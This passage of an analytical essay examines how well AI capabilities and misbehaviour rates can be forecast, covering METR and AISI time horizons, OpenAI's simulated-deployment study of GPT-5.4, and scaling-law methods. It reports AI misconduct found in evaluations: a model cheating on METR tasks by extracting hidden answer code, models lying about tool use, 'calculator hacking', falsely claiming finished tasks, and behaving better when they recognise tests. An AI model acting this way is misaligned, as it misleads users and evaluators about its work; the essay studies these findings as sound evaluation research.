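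In a January note on the limits of the time-horizon measure (METR, 2026), the author admits having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The ranges are wide mainly because METR has too few long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the method, points out that the tasks a model solves about half the time matter most in estimating its horizon. For the strongest models, those are the longest tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, METR can tell that its horizon is long but has little evidence of how long, so the upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower limit is. In January, METR (2026) got noticeably narrower ranges for recent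 models by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR has since warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

AISI has the same problem with its cyber time horizons. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. These results give a lower bound on the model's ability but hardly any upper bound, the reverse of what ten failures in ten attempts would give.

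A confidence interval is also a poor guide to what the tester expects. The interval for Opus 4.5 reached 20 hours 25 minutes, but METR wrote when it published the figure that it would be surprised to find a horizon of 20 hours or more. METR had used the model and seen its other benchmark results, and the bootstrap took neither into account, so the interval overstated METR's uncertainty.

Intervals can also leave out sources of uncertainty. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, although some times come from only a few people and others are estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times could have a much larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if it were as large as the typical difference between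 one person and another. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of the trend may be easier to test than forecasts of a single model's horizon.

Even the trend can mislead someone who wants to predict the next model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but that range shows how much the trend depends on each existing model, not how far a new one might depart from it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend implied. This was not a mistake by AISI, which says explicitly that its curve is not a prediction.

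A doubling also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expects the same uncertainty at every length will be too cautious at some lengths and too confident at others. Fithian's estimates also did better than the originals on proper scoring rules when tested on held-out data.

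A forecast has to include the scoring method, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating attempts as failures. The estimate would be 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

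Suppose OpenAI had published "5 to 40 hours" beforehand as its own 95% forecast of METR's result. It makes sense to measure width and misses in doublings here, because the possible values cover such a wide span. The range is 3 doublings wide, and each doubling by which the result missed would cost 2/0.05 = 40:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimate | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 3 |
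| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 36 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Over 113 |

The same runs would make the forecast excellent or terrible, depending on the treatment. OpenAI would have had to specify the treatment in advance so that it couldn't later choose whichever made the forecast look better.

### Abilities that nobody listed

One objection is that the most important surprises are new kinds of ability. Nobody can give a probability to an ability they haven't thought of, so there is no forecast in whose tail the result could fall.

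The objection is right about specific abilities, but developers can forecast broader categories. A developer could give the probability that, within a year, someone will show that its model has a serious ability that the card doesn't list. Suppose this had happened with three of its last ten models. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate such probabilities, adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the total, giving (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 33%. If it happened to the next model, the developer could fairly say it had expected something of the kind. Under that forecast, the probability of it happening to all of the next five models would be about 0.4%. If it did, the developer should conclude that its testing had become worse or its models harder to test.

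Some new kinds of ability are also easier to foresee than they look. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements this November. According to Newsroom America, the update includes more open-ended tasks, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A forecast of time horizons on the old tasks would not have helped predict this result. But a developer could easily have estimated beforehand the probability that METR's staff would find at least one design useful.

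The category has to be defined before the finding is known, because anyone can make a result look improbable by describing it in enough detail. "The model broke into a university network" might have had a probability of 20%. "The model broke into that network on its third attempt, through that particular flaw" would have had a tiny one, even though both describe the same event. Someone without a stake in the answer should also decide whether a finding belongs in the category, since people can easily disagree about what counts as "serious".

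A catch-all forecast, like a general warning in a drug brochure, is too vague to predict a specific outcome. A developer that gave a 33% chance to "some serious unlisted ability" did not predict that its model could attack power stations. We can reasonably say that the developer recognized that it might have missed something but did not foresee what it was.

A finding that fits no category should be recorded as "not forecast". Giving it a probability of zero would make its information infinite, as it would for every trivial ability the developer didn't list. Inventing a probability afterwards would be worse, because people who know that something happened tend to think it was likely all along.

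## A test of predictions fixed in advance: GPT-5.4

In March 2026, OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in 20 different ways once people were using it in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes the method and compares later estimates with real conversations. The forecasts are about propensity rather than capability, so they can't settle whether a capability was unexpected, but they do show how a developer can commit to a number in advance and what happens when that number is wrong.

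### How the simulation works

To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues took conversations that people had had with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Prompts written to tempt the model to lie about using a tool would have revealed little about ordinary use, because most users never write such prompts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. If the new model lied about tools in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast was 20 per 100,000. After the release, the team applied the same grading instructions to real replies and compared the two rates.

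The method also includes an automated search of the simulated replies for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team can add any it finds to the list before fixing the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and anyone running the model in their own software. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. Most of the others cover deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

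Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user, which would make a forecast of bad behaviour based on that test too low.

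### The registered hypotheses

The team registered three hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers record their plans in advance. The first was that simulation would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model. The second was that simulation would be more accurate than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests built from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

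For the two comparisons, the team used a proper scoring rule and averaged the scores across categories. It revised its forecasts once and later corrected two errors in the figures for comparison, so there are three sets of results. Each cell gives the number of categories in which simulation scored better, followed by the p-value for the average score:

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
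|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

No version convincingly beat the assumption that nothing would change, and in the final version, the simulation's average score was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the observed 207. GPT-5.2 had also presented made-up facts as true in 268 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 127, but the rate rose to 322. Without this category, the average would have favoured the simulation.

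One of the errors was in the same category, where the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was, so correcting the rate weakened the case for the team's own method.

Williams and colleagues partly attribute the overall result to GPT-5.4 often behaving much like GPT-5.2, which made "no change" hard to beat. They also think their simulation has a fixed bias that matters most when rates barely move. Simulation came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Their explanation seems right, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

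The result against Challenging Prompts is slightly better, with a p-value of 0.047. To calculate it, the team reversed the signs of the nine score differences in all 2^9 = 512 possible combinations. In 24 of these, the average favours simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did, and 24/512 is 0.047. The team says this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

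The rival forecasts were also rather weak. For each category, the team fitted a straight line (on logarithmic scales) to the test scores and real rates of only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the forecast from simulation was 12.0.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team assumed that its search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the search would have caught one new behaviour in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common and already known to the team. A behaviour just below the threshold could still happen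 more than 2,800 times a day in a product that gave 100 million replies a day.

### The 92% figure

In the study, simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The comparison covers only disallowed content, and only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The other nine come from two other releases, and the team made those predictions retrospectively. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction.

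Without the restriction to large changes, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, both were right in seven of nine. Large changes reasonably matter more, but a reader of a forecast can't apply that restriction before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure in its key points without the restriction, and leaves out the failure to beat the previous model's rates.

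### Calculator hacking

The largest error was on what the team calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the predicted change was a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

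OpenAI had known about the behaviour since GPT-5.1, so the behaviour was not unexpected. It is harder to say whether its frequency was unexpected, because the team published no prediction intervals. Williams and colleagues include error bars in their appendix charts, but these cover only one standard error of sampling. Sampling error can't explain the miss, because in 700,000 replies the forecast implies about 12 cases and the observed rate implies about 246.

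OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for the GPT-5 series were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of outcomes would be within a factor of about 3.2, which gives a rough range of 0.5 to 5.5 for calculator hacking. OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. A factor of 15 would extend the range to about 26, which is still below 35.2.

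By that standard, the frequency was clearly unexpected. But OpenAI could not have published this range in March, because the record includes the GPT-5.4 forecasts themselves. OpenAI might also have chosen a much wider range for behaviour involving tools if it had known how poorly the simulation reproduced the tools. A forecast that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of three, both here and for lying about tools.

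The team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. It had GPT-5.4 reply in simulation to openings from its own real conversations, then compared the results with what the model had actually done. Using the same conversations removed any effect of users asking for different things. The team estimates that its worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation. The miss is therefore better evidence of a faulty test than of an unforeseeable change in the model.

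Tools are hard to simulate because their responses depend on things outside the conversation, such as websites and files. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, the team had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to network services. Another judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

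### The forecasts in the system card

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, which it says was before the release. But its sample of real conversations began on 12 March, which it says was seven days after the release, and that puts the release on 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain the mismatch. In any case, OpenAI's system card, dated 5 March, already included forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

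The results in the paper mostly concern the revised forecasts of 20 April. By then, GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than six weeks. The team had made the simulation more realistic but says nobody on it looked at the results until the next day. That protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the answers. Still, these are not the forecasts that OpenAI had when it decided to release the model, and the earlier ones were worse. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

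| Category | System card, 5 March | Revised forecast, 20 April | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Of the card's 11 forecasts, 10 were too low. The card implied that eight of the 11 kinds of content would become less common than with GPT-5.2, but the paper's figures show that eight became more common. OpenAI had also expected the real rates to be lower than its forecasts, because its other safeguards would stop some bad replies.

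The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's measurements changed between the two documents. For example, GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content is 59.5 in the card but 88.7 in the paper. Some of the apparent increase for GPT-5.4 may therefore come from the change in measurement.

OpenAI summed up its forecasts in the card by writing that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior", but it gave no figure for "very significant". Extremist content became more than five times as common but still appeared in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 replies. Readers can tell that the card's numerical forecasts were wrong, but whether the summary was also wrong depends on what OpenAI meant by "very significant".

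### What the simulation cannot predict

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not establish what GPT-5.4 can do, because the openings come from people using an older model for ordinary purposes. A simulation might show how often the new model writes working attack code for such people, but not the hardest attack an expert could get from it with a purpose-built harness. If GPT-5.4 can do something that nobody ever asked GPT-5.2 to do, that ability may never appear in the simulation.

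OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing it. The team suggests including a larger share of risky conversations and correcting the estimate for this. That would help with known risks, but not with a failure that depends on a new tool that never appears in old conversations.

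The grader is another weakness, because the forecast and the result both depend on the same grading instructions. If GPT-5 Thinking missed some form of deception, it would miss it both times, and the two rates could match perfectly while both being much too low. For many kinds of deception, the grader also has to read the model's reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning makes the model's intentions clear.

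### A version for outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main test, because the conversations are private. The team tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

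In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the team, extended this to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were years older than the model. Overall, its errors were about 37 times as large for six categories closely connected to tools and long tasks as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of that kind, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

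Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts for one category, hiding uncertainty, became far less accurate.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that both methods may just be measuring how good the models are in general. They had no private data from the other companies, so they couldn't check whether the rankings matched behaviour in real use.

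OpenAI did all of this work itself, so it is not an independent replication. An outside group with early access to a model could use WildChat to make forecasts and publish them before the release. But only the developer could score the forecasts properly, unless it published the rates it later observed.

### Later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, again includes forecasts from simulated conversations. One is that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break the company's rules on harassment. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and warns of "significant biases". These biases are visible in the charts, which show GPT-5.4's real rates next to the rates from a simulation of the same model.

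The choice between those two rates affects how good GPT-5.5 looks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, saw a rise in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human, along with large improvements in other kinds of deception. He thought GPT-5.5's results were about as good overall as those of the simulated GPT-5.4.

The GPT-5.5 card came out two days after the team first looked at the GPT-5.4 results, but OpenAI presented the new forecasts without explaining how the previous card's forecasts had turned out. The later paper gives detailed scores for the revised forecasts but only summary scores for the ones registered in March.

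OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's system card includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison helps in choosing between the models, but testing the method's accuracy later would require a predicted rate to compare with Astra's real behaviour. OpenAI could make such checks routine by listing the previous card's forecasts in each new card, next to the rates it later observed.

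## How well a new model's capabilities can be predicted

It would be unfair to blame a developer for not registering capability predictions if nobody could make good ones. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by running the finished model. Before a model exists, researchers have to predict its capabilities by extrapolating from smaller or older models. They can predict some things very accurately this way, but not always the things people worry about.

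### From small training runs to a large one

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, usually according to a formula such as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and c is a floor that the loss never goes below. Suppose the floor is 1.50, and three training runs, each with ten times the computing of the last, end with losses of 2.50, 2.40 and 2.31 (invented figures). The part above the floor falls by a tenth each time, from 1.00 to 0.90 to 0.81. The next run should therefore end at about 1.50 + 0.73 = 2.23.

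OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and that the prediction was very accurate. Marin reports a similar result for its own open series of models, Delphi. Its page about one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that a registered forecast of the largest model's loss was within 0.2% of the result.

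The uncertainty around such forecasts is harder to estimate. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the results at all larger scales only 61% of the time. Some shortfall is normal when every result has to fall inside its interval, but a developer that published such intervals would probably be overconfident.

Also, most people want to know what a model will be able to do, and they can't tell from a predicted loss of 2.23 whether it will be able to write a working program.

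### From loss to a test score

To get from loss or general ability to a test score, forecasters often use an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If a model's score is a logistic function of a quantity z that rises steadily as models improve, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% as z goes from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4. A forecaster who has tested only models that score about 2% has very little evidence of when scores will start to rise quickly.

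OpenAI used a related formula to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The logarithm makes progress visible when success is rare, because an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before it began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

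OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the hardest problems, since nobody can estimate a trend from models that almost never succeed. But leaving them out also excludes the kind of result people call unexpected, such as a model's first success on a problem that all earlier models failed to solve.

OpenAI also gave an example of a task on which performance was hard to predict, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contains examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, and then asks about a bet whose result doesn't match the odds. If someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and wins, the right answer is still that the bet was a mistake. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating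 from the smaller models would have given the wrong direction, although OpenAI noted that another team had recently found similar reversals.

Most outsiders can't afford to train a series of models for a forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. It found that one measure of general ability, a weighted average of scores on standard tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and that three such averages together accounted for about 97%. It then fitted S-curves to predict scores on other tasks from these three averages.

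In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues registered their curves and promised to check them against new models four months later. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any they had used to fit the curves. The predictions were accurate on four tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. On school mathematics problems, the predictions for models prompted without worked reasoning were "a bit off", but still better than predictions based on training compute.

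This is better evidence than a fit to old data, but the method needs a new model's scores on standard tests before it can predict the model's scores on others. A developer could use the method to predict scores on tests it hasn't run yet. To predict the scores of a model it hasn't trained, the developer would first have to predict the standard scores.

### Forecasts by release date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how good the best available model would be on a future date, whoever made it. They started from either the release date or the amount of training compute. From each, they predicted test scores directly, or first predicted general ability and converted that into a score. They measured general ability either with Ruan and colleagues' main measure or with a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better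 one. This makes six methods, which the team tried out on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error in percentage points:

| Route to the test score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through general ability | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |

For its real forecasts, the team used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for almost all leading models. It tested 17 models in a simple harness on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, and on Cybench. It also made forecasts for the best publicly reported harnesses, and used METR's data for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research on which human experts score 1. In February 2025, it published these forecasts:

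| Test | January 2026, simple harness | January 2026, best harness | Strong performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 with the best harness (range October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 with the best harness (range April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1 in December 2026 (range August 2025 to May 2033) |

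Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That is between the two forecasts for January and much closer to the higher one, 87%. But OpenAI's audit of the test implies that at least 82 of its 500 tasks had faulty checks. If those checks rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 84%, so the 87% forecast may have been too high because of flaws in the test.

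The Cybench forecast is harder to judge because its accuracy depends heavily on which result is used. GPT-5 scored below 50% in both harnesses that Lin and colleagues tried, lower than either forecast. However, GPT-5 was already several months old by January, and Pimpale and colleagues were predicting the best model's score.

Their date ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the one for RE-Bench is almost eight years wide, so hardly any result could have contradicted it. They tested their methods on past results that covered short periods, some only two months long, so they had little evidence of how well the methods would work almost a year ahead.

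### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities of language models are "emergent", meaning small models do no better than chance at a task and larger ones suddenly do well. If they were right, tests on small models might give a developer no warning of what a large one could do. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task.

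Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80% to 99%, it improves modestly on a test that gives credit for each token, but goes from almost useless to quite good on one that counts only perfect answers.

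*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a formula for how the pass rate changes with model size. It assumes that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero as a power of the model's size, N, at the same rate for every token. Since the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, the pass rate is roughly exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants. The negative logarithm of the pass rate is then roughly cN^(−α), which has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, with model size in place of compute.

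The practical problem remains despite Schaeffer and colleagues' reply, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An attacker needs an exploit that works, and one with 95% of the right tokens may do nothing. The reply still helps forecasters, because a developer can measure the steady improvement that all-or-nothing scores hide and use it to estimate when whole answers will start to succeed.

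Ruan and colleagues retested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They used dozens of models instead of about five and found that the scores followed smooth S-curves. They could often predict where the steep part of a curve would begin from models that scored only slightly better than chance. An apparent jump may therefore come from testing too few models, as well as from the choice of score.

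A better metric doesn't always make a model's capabilities easier to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice results to the probability that models give to wrong answers. For example, a larger model might give the right answer a probability of 35%, up from 25% in a smaller model, but still get the question wrong because it gives one wrong answer 40%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews later work, concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregular results but doesn't eliminate them.

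### How reliable the newer methods are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse, went up and down, or jumped. This standard is rather strict, because the team counted S-shaped improvement as a failure for being hard to extrapolate. Some of the other 28 tasks might be predictable with a better formula.

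A predictable trend in one research set-up may not appear in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues, who compared the two, conclude that researchers have to check for a predictable trend in their own set-up. A developer therefore can't assume it can forecast scores on a test just because someone else did.

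Adding steps to a forecast can also make it worse. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) predicted the accuracy of models with training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of the models they had fitted. They found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting loss first. The two-step method often fit the existing data more closely, but small errors in the predicted loss grew when it was converted to accuracy. Pimpale and colleagues got better results with an intermediate step in three of four comparisons, so whether the extra step helps probably depends on how well the intermediate measure tracks test performance.

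The most encouraging recent results come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Small models usually score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, so the team gave them varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. More help improved scores in much the same way as more training compute did. The team could therefore fit one S-curve to both, using only small models, and then predict a large model's unaided score.

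One forecasting method, tested on Marin's Delphi models, predicted the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. It used only models with at most a thousandth of the largest one's compute. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

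The team tested finished models and did not register forecasts in advance, so it could have adjusted its method after seeing the results. The kinds of help it tested also require a worked solution or a much stronger model. This requirement is suited to mathematics problems, but there may be no solution to show the model for a kind of cyberattack that nobody has carried out.

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicts when an ability will appear during a single training run. Howe studied induction, a very simple ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and used tiny models for the language experiments. A component that attends to the previous token forms before induction does, so Howe used it as a warning signal. In 30 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the warning came about 975 training steps early, or roughly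 15% of the way through training. In all 15 runs set aside for testing, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step range.

But the signal failed to beat training loss in a registered comparison of how well each ranked the runs. Both had a correlation of 0.977. Howe argues that the signal was still much more useful because loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. That seems right, but Howe switched to this measure after seeing the result. In an earlier experiment on other small networks, a different signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it failed its registered confirmation because it raised false alarms in new runs where the ability never appeared.

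Howe registered these predictions in a personal code repository, not with an outside body. The preprint also warns that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, so its results are weak evidence that anyone could forecast a capability such as hacking in a leading model.

### Why forecasts miss

Any extrapolation assumes that new models will improve in roughly the same way as old ones. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to models that had improved mainly through more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They warned that progress might be faster if developers trained models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can produce very different models even from similar amounts of pretraining. A developer knows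 more than outsiders about its next training method, but may have tried it on only a few small models.

A new harness can also make a forecast wrong after the model is finished. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. In their forecasts, the choice of harness changed the predicted date for reaching 90% by almost two years. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that the choice of harness can still make a very large difference.

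Forecasters also need a test with scores from earlier models. Cybench has many such scores, so a developer can extrapolate from them. Before Lin and colleagues' contest, no comparable series existed for AI agents competing with professionals on that university network. OpenAI could have predicted that GPT-5 would be better at cyber tasks in general, but someone would still have had to judge what that meant for a real network.

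### What a developer could register today

Before it finishes training a model, a developer could reasonably register predictions of the model's final loss and its scores on existing tests where smaller models show a clear trend. It would need to specify the version of each test, the conditions and the scoring method. The predicted ranges should be fairly wide. If the errors of Pimpale and colleagues' two best methods followed a bell curve, a 95% range would extend 16 to 19 points on either side of the prediction. A developer with a good series of its own smaller models might do better, as OpenAI did on HumanEval.

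Such a forecast mainly tests how well a developer understands its own training. By the time it releases the model, the developer has already measured most of these scores, but it doesn't know how much higher other people will get the model to score. None of the scaling methods above predicts that directly, so the developer would also have to forecast the best score that outsiders will publish, based on what they achieved with its previous models. Nobody has much experience with such forecasts, so one miss should not count heavily against a developer, though a long run of misses in the same direction should.

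Developers can't yet be expected to predict a model's scores within a narrow range when it relies on a training method they have never tried at a small scale or a harness that nobody has built. They also can't forecast a score for an ability that has no test, though they can give a probability that someone will find a serious ability of that kind. A regulator could reasonably have asked OpenAI to predict GPT-5's score on Cybench, but not its rank against ten professionals in a contest that others would design, using software that others would build.

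## Expected by whom: the developer or the field

If a developer published no forecast of a capability, it may have missed something that other specialists expected, or it may have known about the capability and not disclosed it. The system card would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires finding out what the developer had published, what its staff believed, and what specialists elsewhere expected.

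### Three standards

Under the developer-relative standard, a capability is unexpected unless the model's developer stated in a publication before a given date that it expected the capability. A general caution that tests may understate the model's capabilities doesn't make a particular capability expected, just as a warning about a class of drugs doesn't make a particular reaction expected.

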